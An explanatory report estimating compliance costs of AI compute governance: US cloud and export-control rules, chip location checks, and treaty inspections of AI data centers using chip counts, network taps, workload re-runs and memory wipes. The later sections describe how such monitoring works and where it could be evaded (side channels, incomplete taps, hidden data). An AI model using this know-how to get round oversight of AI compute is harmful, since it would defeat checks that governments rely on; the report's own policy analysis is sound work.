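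An AI accelerator is a specialized chip that does many simple calculations at once. Companies train and run AI models on clusters of thousands of accelerators linked by fast networks. A cloud provider owns such clusters and rents out computing time, sometimes to customers in other countries who rent it out again. Nvidia, the best-known designer of accelerators, sells to cloud providers and AI companies around the world.

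### Identifying foreign cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of every foreign customer, much as banks check theirs (Federal Register, 2024). Each provider would write an identification program, keep the records for two years, and report foreign customers who used its computers to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The table shows the department's estimates for a single provider.

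| Task | Hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking new customers, per year | 33–330 | $3,900–$38,900 |
| Updating the program, per year | 36–312 | $4,900–$39,600 |
| Certifying it to the government, per year | 13–29 | $1,700–$3,600 |
| Reports on foreign resellers and customers, per year | 28–80 | $4,100–$11,000 |
| Explaining the rules to foreign resellers, once | 130 | $15,700 |

The yearly tasks take between 110 and 751 hours in total. The upper figure is close to the 792 hours that US officials expect a nuclear plant to spend on its accounts and design information, and even the lower is about 20 times what an acetone plant spends on its declaration. The dollar figures are based on hourly rates of $118 for a manager and $157 for a lawyer, double their average wages to allow for benefits and overhead. The $56.52 rate for CWC paperwork has no such allowance, so the hours are easier to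 compare than the dollars.

The department estimated the cost to the whole industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The upper figure is more than 600 times the lower one, mainly because the department didn't know how many firms it was regulating. Its low estimate assumes 25 affected firms, 20 of which would do most of the work, and its high estimate assumes 1,837. The larger count of firms comes from industries that resell cloud services, and the department admitted it had no data on how many telecommunications resellers sold cloud services.

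The estimate may be too low for the biggest providers, though. Its hours for checking customers cover only 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year per firm, at 20 minutes each. A provider that opened 100,000 such accounts would need about 33,000 hours, worth $3.9 million, unless it automated the checks. The department also seems to have miscalculated its own costs. It gave $409,200 for reviewing 500 notifications, but the staff, hours and wages it listed come to $1,023,000.

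The proposal was based on two executive orders. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the one that was the basis for the reports on AI training. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule on either part of the proposal.

### Reporting large models and clusters

The Bureau of Industry and Security also based a September 2024 proposal on the since-revoked order. It would have required a company to notify the bureau every quarter if it planned, within the next six months, to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations or to acquire a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ calculations a second. Such a cluster is equivalent to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022.

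The notification could have been a short email, but the bureau would then have sent questions about the company's training plans, cybersecurity, safety test results, and who held its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify anything unclear. If it later fell below the thresholds, it would have had to confirm that every quarter for nearly two years.

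The bureau estimated that the rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, and expected it to cover between zero and 15 companies. If it covered 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year. The bureau gave no dollar figure, but at $118 an hour the annual cost would be about $39,000 per company and $590,000 in total. The bureau expected more companies to reach the thresholds as AI advanced, unless it raised the thresholds.

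The Defense Production Act, the law behind the proposal, lets the government inspect a company's premises as well as its books. The bureau asked only for written answers, so its estimate is more useful for judging the cost of declarations than of inspections.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, still objected that quarterly reports would burden both the companies and the officials who had to read them. It asked for reports once or twice a year instead, and for 60 days to answer follow-up questions (CCIA, 2024).

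By the official estimate, the companies had little money at stake. If the hours rise in proportion to the number of reports, annual reporting would save each company about 250 hours a year, worth $29,500. The association's request makes more sense if companies expected answering the questions to take much longer than the bureau estimated, or if they wanted to submit sensitive information less often. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

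In February 2026, a tracker of federal rules listed no final version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. The proposal has probably lapsed, since the executive order behind it has been revoked.

### Accepting inspections in exchange for chips

One US rule comes closer to an inspection regime. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security created an approval that lets data centers abroad receive advanced chips without a separate license for each export. Data centers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo can't apply.

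The operator has to disclose a good deal to get this approval:

- its current and potential customers
- any dealings with organizations on US blacklists
- its physical security, cybersecurity and staff access rules
- its network design, suppliers and plan for controlling how customers use the chips

The operator's government must give the United States assurances about the safe use of the technology. After approval, the operator reports twice a year on its stock of chips, its customers and what they use the chips for. It must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

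Data center operators apply voluntarily, because otherwise they must wait for individual licenses, which the government may refuse. This gives them a reason to accept inspections. Chemical plants in most countries had no such reason, since their governments joined the CWC on their behalf. Because applying is voluntary, the operators who do so are probably those with the lowest compliance costs or the most to gain from the chips, so their costs may not be typical.

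The bureau revised the approval three months later as part of the much larger AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, companies had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025 and its basic security requirements for approved data centers from January 2026. But the bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026. It is unclear in what form the approval for data centers survives.

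Companies that prepared for the Diffusion Rule may have spent money on lawyers and security plans for nothing. Official estimates don't include such costs because they assume that a rule takes effect and stays the same.

A rule from January 2026 shows how much else an official estimate can leave out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the bureau's presumption that it would refuse licenses to export certain chips to China with case-by-case review. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes regulations, the bureau expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, which works out to about 17 minutes per application.

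Filling in the form might take only seventeen minutes, but gathering what it requires takes longer. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a law firm's advice to clients, lists some of the conditions. The exporter must describe the physical security at the customer's site and confirm that an independent American laboratory will review every shipment before it leaves. The firm expected applications only from exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply". The 28.3 hours don't include the laboratory's fee or the lawyers' bills, which are also compliance costs.

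### Remote access by Chinese companies

Export controls on chips did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November to close that gap. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know that it will provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

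"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is a small cluster by current standards, and less than 1 percent of the size that would have triggered a report under the September 2024 proposal.

The new work required of chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centers is mostly investigating who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The threshold also applies across data centers that work together as a unit, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This could leave some machines idle while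 others are full, which would cost more than the paperwork.

The duties continue after a sale. If a data center starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator then needs a license, even if the data center bought its chips years earlier. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

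The rule also requires a license for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but makes an exception for companies based in the United States if the exporter files reports. An American cloud provider in Malaysia would therefore face some extra paperwork, while a Malaysian competitor might have to wait for permission to buy. Differences like this can matter more to a company than its own costs, as chemical firms found when their competitors were not inspected.

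The rule is in force, but the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how sites are added up to be key issues for industry.

### Chips that confirm their location

Some members of Congress want to detect smuggling by checking where chips are. In one common design, a trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away. This works only if the chip's owner can't copy the key and someone runs servers near enough to the data centers.

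The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require such checks or something similar for advanced chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips within a year of the bill becoming law (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be a signal from the chip, but the department could instead choose regular audits or stocktaking at the customer's site.

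The choice between signals, audits and written company statements would decide who pays. Signals require the chip maker to develop software or hardware. Audits shift much of the work to the data center, which has to show its chips to the auditors. A written statement costs the company little to produce, but whoever signs it could face penalties if the chips are found elsewhere.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, complains that periodic audits would give companies time to move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive. The IAEA uses random and short-notice inspections partly to prevent this. Rehman also notes that the 2025 version of the bill had shorter deadlines, and assumes that industry pressure lengthened them. That assumption is plausible but unproven.

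The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, replied that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this".

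Foster's account is secondhand, and he said Nvidia had put nothing in writing. The company did not respond to reporters' questions about it. Even if he is right, a smaller chip maker may struggle to do what Nvidia can, and a feasible system can still be expensive or insecure. But the association's objection is weaker against the text that Rehman quotes, which requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law.

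Nvidia has also objected on security grounds, arguing in an August 2025 blog post that kill switches and backdoors in chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. This argument only partly applies to location checks, which don't need a switch that turns the chip off. But any system that responds to outside messages gives attackers something to probe, and customers doing secret work may not want their chips to respond at all.

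Supporters reply that export controls can't work if smuggling is easy. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes smuggling as large-scale and assesses whether location checks would be a cost-effective way to improve enforcement.

The cost per chip is unclear, partly because Foster and the association were arguing about feasibility. It would depend heavily on how many chips the development cost is spread across. As an invented example, suppose a system costs $50 million to design and run. A company that sells five million chips would pay $10 per chip, while one that sells 50,000 would pay $1,000. If each chip sells for $30,000, that is about 0.03 percent of the price for the large company and more than 3 percent for the small one.

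Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by early December 2026. In November it was one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China. His support improved the chances of new chip controls, but the article doesn't name the Chip Security Act.

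### How do these objections compare with those of chemical firms?

Some of the technology companies' complaints are nearly the same as the chemical industry's. In comments on the first major chip controls, issued in October 2022, SIA (2024) accepted that targeted controls were necessary but asked officials to consider the harm from "regulatory complexity, uncertainty, and burden". The chemical industry's international association supported its treaty but resisted changes that would add complexity or effort. Both industries also argued about how often they had to host visits or file reports. The treaty capped routine visits to chemical firms, while the technology companies could only ask the bureau for fewer reports.

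Arguments about which facilities to cover have more serious consequences in computing. When governments considered covering more chemical plants, most of the added plants would have faced a few hours of paperwork a year, whereas a data center that crosses the 12-million threshold may need a license to keep a customer.

Secrecy is also a harder problem for a cloud provider than for a chemical company, which can decide for itself which pipe labels to cover. Many of the secrets on a cloud provider's computers belong to its customers. If the provider reports who they are and how they use its chips, it reveals information they may have wanted to keep from a foreign government. Chip makers also fear that a monitoring system could make their chips easier to break into, a risk that covering labels doesn't create for a chemical plant.

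Chip exporters and data centers also have different legal exposure from chemical firms, which answer mainly for their own plants and records. Under the November rule, an exporter or data center can face legal trouble over who owns its customer's parent company. Morrison Foerster also warns that the bureau made "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some earlier services to Chinese companies were legal. A company may therefore have to pay lawyers to review business it thought was settled.

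The largest difference between the CWC and the chip rules is their effect on trade. American chemical companies supported the CWC partly because hundreds of millions of dollars a year in trade would have been at risk if the United States had stayed out. The chip rules have mostly closed markets. The approval for data centers is an exception, because an operator who accepts inspections can buy chips more easily. Chip makers might be more willing to support verification if it opened markets in the same way.

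### Compliance costs and lost sales

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter that ended in April 2025, after the US government began to require a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The charge covered chips and supply commitments for which Nvidia no longer expected to find buyers. It was 26 times the highest official estimate of the January 2024 proposal's annual cost to the entire cloud industry.

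That loss came from a restriction on sales, so it is not a compliance cost as defined here. Nvidia would have lost the same sales if nobody had inspected a data center. Counting such losses as a cost of verification would make inspections look far more expensive than they are, because a treaty could in principle verify what companies do without banning any sales.

Suppose a data center in Southeast Asia rents 3,000 accelerators to a Chinese company at $2 an hour each. These figures are invented. The contract brings in about $53 million a year. If the operator spends 1,000 hours of lawyers' time on ownership checks and a license application, at $157 an hour, compliance costs $157,000. If the government refuses the license, the operator loses the contract but can rent the chips to someone else. If it finds a new customer at the same price after three months, it loses about $13 million, more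 than 80 times the cost of compliance.

Some lost sales do count as compliance costs. If the government takes three months to grant a license and the chips sit idle in the meantime, the operator loses the same $13 million because of the checking, even though the sale was legal all along. Compliance also causes the loss if a customer leaves because it doesn't want a foreign government to see its name, or buys a rival's chip because that one doesn't report its location. The official hour counts include none of these losses. To estimate them, a company would need to know how long licenses take and how easily its customers can buy elsewhere.

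## What would treaty inspection cost the operator of an AI data center?

Staff time for hosting inspectors would probably be one of the smaller costs. A data center that rents out 100,000 AI chips at $2.50 an hour takes in $6 million a day, so little more than an hour's revenue could cover the labor cost of a large inspection. Monitoring that slowed the chips by 1 percent would cost the data center about $22 million a year. No such monitoring system is in use yet, and most published figures for these systems are calculations or targets. Depending on the assumptions, the total cost ranges from about 0.5 percent to almost 9 percent of the site's revenue.

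### What would inspectors ask for?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, is one of the most detailed proposals. It draws on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts about how to check AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. An operator above that scale would declare which chips it owns and what it used them for. The declaration of use would be far more sensitive than anything a chemical plant files, because it would include model weights, training code, training data and users' requests. Inspectors wouldn't normally read this material; secured computers would test it and show little more than whether it complied with the rules.

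Checking which chips the operator owns is fairly simple. *Summary Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an approach from Scher and Thiergart (2024) in which inspectors count chips, examine them for tampering, audit the site's security and set up cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as possible today, though labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a judgment by Wasil and colleagues (2024) that physical inspection needs some more research but no technological breakthrough.

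Inspectors could check a random sample of servers. If a site has 12,500 servers with eight chips each and 1 percent of the servers are missing or altered, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. At ten minutes per server, the check would take 50 hours of escorted work, or about three days for two teams. If technicians had to switch off each sampled server for an hour, the operator would lose only $6,000 in rental income.

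Counting chips doesn't show what they computed, so most proposals add some form of measurement. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much work the chips did, then checking whether the declared work accounts for it. Suppose 100,000 chips run all day, which is 2.4 million chip-hours, and the declared work should have taken 2.2 million. The unexplained 200,000 chip-hours could come from about 8,300 chips running undeclared work all day, or from inefficient software. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could offer technical help to operators who are less efficient than expected.

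Another option is to monitor network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes doing this where the data center connects to the outside world, so that nobody has to attach a device to every chip. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a related system in a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. It would work as follows:

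1. A device called a network tap copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips and computes "hashes", short fingerprints that don't reveal the content.
2. The inspectorate receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectorate picks some hashes at random.
4. The operator feeds the matching data into a small, isolated cluster inside the data center.
5. That cluster runs the same work again and checks that the result matches.

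Baker and colleagues cite Shavit (2023) among the earlier proposals to repeat random segments of a training run. For the results of a re-run to match the original exactly, the operator has to record details such as the model's weights, the software versions and how the work was divided among chips. Cankaya argues that the only necessary detail that changes constantly while a model is answering users is the number of requests the chips process together.

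The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the size of the site. If 3,000 random checks find no mismatch, the inspectorate can be 95 percent confident that at most 0.1 percent of the records are false, whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. Large operators can therefore spread the cost over more chips.

Taps work only if they intercept nearly all communication, as MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) points out. An operator might therefore also have to accept filters on its power lines, shielding around its servers and sensors that detect hidden radio signals.

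A simpler method is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Training a large model requires much faster links between chips than running one does, and experiments in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* support using this difference to tell the two apart. The operator wouldn't have to share any traffic, but it could no longer use those chips for large training runs when customer demand is low.

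Inspection would take up the time of some people who never meet an inspector in the server hall. Baker and colleagues propose interviews and regular private visits to the inspectorate's office, so that would-be whistleblowers can speak without standing out. They counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If 1,254 people each spent half a working day on interviews and visits twice a year, the company would lose about 10,000 working hours a year.

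### How good are the estimates?

The table shows the main published figures. A "pod" here is a group of a few hundred chips with its own fast network.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storing usage data for later checks | About 0.01% of the cost of running the model | Calculation by Baker and colleagues |
| Replacing 4 million chips that have security flaws | $120 billion | Calculation by Baker and colleagues |
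| Adding monitoring to existing hardware | Under 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally under 1% | Target set by Cankaya |
| Time to install it | Weeks or months | Target set by Cankaya |
| Wiping a pod's working memory | Tens of minutes | Estimate by Cankaya from data speeds |
| Wiping a pod's disks | Hours | Estimate by Cankaya from data speeds |
| Isolated cluster for re-running work | Possibly three server racks | Rough guess by Cankaya |
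| Cryptographic proof of one pass through a small language model | 803 seconds on one chip | Measurement that Cankaya reports |

Only the last figure is a measurement, and it applies to a technique that Cankaya regards as a backup plan. The technique would prove that a model produced a given result without revealing the model's weights. At the measured speed, 3,000 proofs would take one chip about 670 hours, which would cost about $1,700 at $2.50 an hour. But the measurement used a model with 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the most advanced models have, and nobody has yet combined such proofs with an exact replay of the chips' rounding errors.

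The targets of 1 and 10 percent are Cankaya's view of what governments and companies would accept, and aren't based on a priced list of parts. At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues use, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, so the targets would allow $30 million or $300 million.

The $120 billion is the cost of replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each, which would apply if inspectors had to rely on security features inside the chips and those features turned out to be faulty. Operators replace their chips every few years anyway, so waiting for a better generation would avoid much of this cost but delay the treaty's checks.

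The estimate for data storage assumes that a company keeps the text going into a model for a month on ordinary drives, at $90 for two terabytes. For the example site, this would cost about $220,000 a year, excluding staff and security. Keeping raw network traffic would cost far more. A link between servers that constantly carries 100 gigabytes a second produces 8,640 terabytes a day, and enough drives to hold one day's traffic would cost about $390,000. An operator could afford to store only a small sample from such links. This is one reason to monitor the site's connection to the outside, which carries much less traffic.

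Neither Baker and colleagues nor Cankaya estimates how many hours an operator's staff would spend. Record-keeping might need little labor once software does it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log the chip-hours of every workload, along with details such as its type, and publish the totals. Cloud providers already measure chip-hours to bill their customers. The new work would be sorting those hours into categories that an inspectorate accepts.

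The preparation time is also doubtful. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies are unbuilt or untested. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, likewise concludes that the technical tools weren't ready to deploy in December 2026. An operator may be able to install a finished product within months, but none is available to order yet.

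### What would 100,000 chips lose?

An hour of a chip's lost work is worth roughly what the chip rents for. In mid-October 2026, customers paid about $2.74 an hour for Nvidia's H100, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late-November prices of $9.52 an hour for the newer B200 and $10.85 for the B300, but these are implied prices and may differ from what customers pay.

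The table applies these prices, and a round $2.50, to a site with 100,000 chips that customers rent around the clock.

| Price per chip-hour | One day's full stop | A constant 1% slowdown, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.50 | $6.0 million | $22 million |
| $2.74 | $6.6 million | $24 million |
| $3.53 | $8.5 million | $31 million |
| $9.52 | $23 million | $83 million |
| $10.85 | $26 million | $95 million |

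If a visit takes 2,000 hours of the operator's staff time, including preparation, that time would cost $314,000 at $157 an hour, the rate US officials used for lawyers' work on the proposed cloud rules. The site earns that much in 75 minutes at the lowest price in the table and in about 17 minutes at the highest. The operator would therefore have good reason to assign more people to a visit if that shortened an interruption even slightly.

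A small permanent slowdown is easy to overlook but expensive. At $2.50 an hour, losing 1 percent of the chips' output would cost as much as 70 such visits a year. Inspectors might cause a slowdown by requiring calculations to run in a fixed order, so that results match when they re-run them. A ban on repeating calculations to save memory would simplify some ways of measuring work, but Baker and colleagues expect it to carry "substantial efficiency costs" for training. Cankaya argues that exact re-running doesn't have to slow a model that is answering users. If that holds in large commercial systems, the slowdown could be close to zero for the chips running such models.

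Partial stops can cost less, depending on how often they happen. Inspectors might occasionally have a pod's memory filled with random data to make sure nothing remains hidden there. If this took half an hour and every pod went through it once a month, the site would lose $1.5 million a year. Wiping the disks as well might bring the total time to four hours, which would raise the annual cost to $12 million. If inspectors chose one pod in 20 each month instead, even the longer procedure would cost $600,000 a year.

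These estimates apply only if the other pods keep working. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results after every step, so stopping one pod can idle all the others. If 100,000 chips are training a single model, a half-hour delay costs $125,000, compared with $375 for a pod of 300 chips that was serving customers by itself. An operator could keep a spare pod ready to take over, or ask inspectors to wait until the company pauses the run for its own reasons.

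Spare capacity lowers all of these costs. A site that rents out only 90 percent of its chips can move customers' work to idle ones during a wipe, and could absorb a 1 percent slowdown without losing a sale. When demand exceeds supply, the full rental price is a better measure of the loss. If a company uses its own chips to develop AI, inspection delays its products, and the delay could cost much more than the rental price or almost nothing.

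### When would a whole site have to stop?

An ordinary inspection shouldn't require the data center to stop all work, because inspectors can examine a few servers at a time and most measurements take place while the chips run. A suspicious result might require a stop. Baker and colleagues list temporarily pausing a cluster as one possible response to unclear evidence, after requests for clarification and closer investigation. A three-day pause would cost the operator $18 million, so if the chance of one is 2 percent each year, the expected loss is $360,000 a year.

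The rate of false alarms would affect how often suspicion arises. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day. At one million checks a day, an error rate of one in a million would produce a false alarm every day, and a rate of one in a billion would produce one about every three years. The cause could be a software bug or a stray particle flipping a bit in memory. Cankaya therefore wants governments to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches. A rule requiring inspectors to repeat a failed test before ordering a pause could save an operator millions of dollars.

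Some proposals would shut a data center down until verification is good enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require chips to stay off unless the inspectorate could be confident that they weren't doing prohibited work. On-site inspectors or another approved method would confirm that the chips remained off. David (in Somerville) thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, because verification isn't good enough yet.

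Only part of that loss would be a compliance cost. Suppose the treaty banned the training that occupied 40 percent of the example site and permitted the customer services on the other 60 percent. The operator would lose the rental income from the first 40 percent because of the ban itself. If the other chips also stayed off because nobody could verify their use, the operator would lose about $1.3 billion more a year, and that would be a cost of verification. Better monitoring would then save the operator money by letting those chips run again.

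### Is a data center like a chemical plant?

A visit to count chips would be much like a chemical inspection, which is a short, escorted check of a declaration. US chemical plants report an average cost of $12,000 per visit, which is less than three minutes' revenue for the example site. A careful count would probably cost more because the site is large and has more to protect, but it would still be a minor expense.

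The comparison with chemical plants is weaker for what happens after inspectors leave. Converting a chemical plant to a new product can take weeks of work on pipes and reactors, while a data center can switch from serving customers to training a model by loading different software. A yearly visit could confirm how many chips are there but would reveal little about how the operator uses them the rest of the year.

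Visits would also be far more frequent than at a US acetone plant. Advanced AI work is done at relatively few sites, and only a small number of companies have the necessary computing power, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so an inspectorate could visit every large site each year. Four visits a year would cost the example operator about $1.3 million in staff time.

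Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) propose an AI inspectorate modeled on the OPCW, with routine visits to the most important facilities. Unusual computing activity would also trigger an inspection automatically, without one government having to accuse another. These triggered inspections might therefore be more common than challenge inspections have been for chemical companies, and the cost to an operator would depend on what counts as unusual.

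### Or like a nuclear plant?

Continuous monitoring of chips has more in common with nuclear safeguards. Both would combine regular accounts with permanent equipment, and imperfect measurements can produce a discrepancy even at an honest operator's site. Dean and Larsen think that thorough auditing could limit the error in their system to about 6 percent, which is the work of 6,000 chips at the example site. A treaty meant to catch smaller violations would need more equipment, as Rokkasho did.

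If inspectors miss an inspection of uranium, they can measure it later, but they can't measure a calculation after the chip has finished it. If a network tap fails for a day, inspectors have to rely on the operator's own logs and other sensors for that day, because counting the hardware later can't show what the chips did. Backup taps might therefore be more useful to an AI operator than backup cameras are to a power station, especially if a gap in the records could lead to a pause.

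Data centers are easier to alter than reprocessing plants because workers can usually reach the cables and racks without protective clothing, and the equipment isn't sealed behind thick concrete. Baker and colleagues think operators could add sensors and some network taps to existing sites. Tapping the fastest connections between chips would be much harder, because engineers would have to redesign parts that sit in the same package as the chip or belong to the manufacturer. Precisely monitoring every data-center chip in the world could take millions of devices. Installing one per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

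Chips also have much shorter lives than reactors. If an operator has to replace a $30 million monitoring system along with its chips every five years, the system costs $6 million a year. A nuclear operator might spread the same amount over 30 years and pay $1 million a year. Some of the monitoring equipment may work with the next generation of chips, though, and the operator can correct a poor design when it upgrades.

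### Customers' data and model weights

The proposals would require operators to keep information that they might otherwise delete. Some AI companies offer customers "zero data retention", meaning that they don't store requests or answers. Re-running a sample of the work is impossible if nobody has kept it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that storage could conflict with privacy rules and suggest ways to reduce the problem:

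- The operator keeps the data for only a few days.
- Large customers store their own records and supply them when inspectors ask.
- Small customers are exempt, apart from occasional identity checks.

Each of these would add work for the operator or lose it some business. If customers worth 1 percent of the example site's revenue moved to a provider outside the treaty, the operator would lose $22 million a year, 100 times the estimated cost of storing the data. The loss would be smaller if the treaty covered all the major providers, because customers would have fewer places to go.

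The weights of an advanced model are a more serious concern. A chemical company that learns a competitor's reaction temperature still has to build a plant, but anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model on rented chips. Suppose a model is worth $2 billion to its owner and a theft would destroy half of that value. If monitoring adds a 0.1 percent yearly chance of theft, the expected cost is $1 million a year. At 2 percent it is $20 million, about the same as a 1 percent slowdown. These probabilities are invented, and the good record of US chemical plants doesn't help much in estimating the real one, because spies from the most capable governments have far more reason to attack an AI company than a chemical plant.

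Cankaya's design is meant to keep secrets inside the building. Only hashes and short verdicts leave, and the operator sees a copy of everything the inspectorate's devices send. An article in Lawfare argues more generally for "privacy-preserving" computation, in which one party runs an agreed test on its own data and the other sees only the result. These methods could protect an AI company better than covered labels protect a chemical plant, but they are also much more complicated, and a flaw could go unnoticed.

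Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that network taps may conflict with the strictest security standards for AI companies, which call for encrypted traffic inside the data center. If inspectors need to read that traffic, the operator has to share a key within a protected system or weaken some of its encryption. Cankaya's team was discussing workarounds.

The treaty's cost to an operator would include only the additional work it requires, as with nuclear accounts. AI companies already have guards, cameras and access logs, and their own reasons to protect model weights, so not all of their security spending would count.

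### Would the cost be small or large?

Even an elaborate inspection is cheap compared with the example site's chips, which cost $3 billion before the operator pays for buildings, cooling or power. Inspection could still be expensive if it interrupts the income the chips earn or exposes the secrets they hold. The table combines the earlier figures into a favorable and an unfavorable set of assumptions for the example site at $2.50 an hour.

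| Yearly cost | Favorable | Unfavorable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff time | $0.9 million (6,000 hours) | $4.7 million (30,000 hours) |
| Added equipment, over five years | $6 million (1% of chip cost) | $60 million (10%) |
| Monthly memory wipes | $1.5 million (30 minutes) | $12 million (4 hours) |
| Slowdown | $2.2 million (0.1%) | $110 million (5%) |
| Expected cost of pauses | $0.1 million (2% chance of one day) | $6 million (10% chance of ten days) |
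| Total | About $11 million | About $190 million |
| Share of revenue | 0.5% | 8.8% |

Staff time is less than a tenth of the total in both columns. Equipment is the largest cost under favorable assumptions, and slowdown is the largest under unfavorable ones. The equipment row shows the cost if the operator pays for everything, and would be lower if the inspectorate supplied the devices, as the IAEA often does. Both columns leave out losses from stolen model weights and departing customers because there is no good basis for estimating them.

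A cost of 0.5 percent is unlikely to stop anyone from building a data center. A cost of 8.8 percent would take most of the profit of a cloud provider with a 10 percent profit margin, unless the provider could raise prices. Raising prices would be easier if competitors had the same costs, so operators would have a strong interest in equal treatment, as the West German and Japanese nuclear industries did.

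The favorable column seems more likely for a treaty that only counts chips or limits the links between them, since neither requires inspectors to handle customers' data. A treaty that checks what each model does would need more equipment and put more secrets at risk, so its cost could be closer to the unfavorable column. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, does not analyze legal and commercial barriers but warns that they may become a problem before the technical limits do.

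If the example site had no monitoring and the draft treaty's rule kept 60 percent of its chips off for lack of verification, the operator would lose about seven times what monitoring would cost it under the unfavorable assumptions. Operators might then support a monitoring system they would otherwise oppose, provided it was ready when the treaty took effect.
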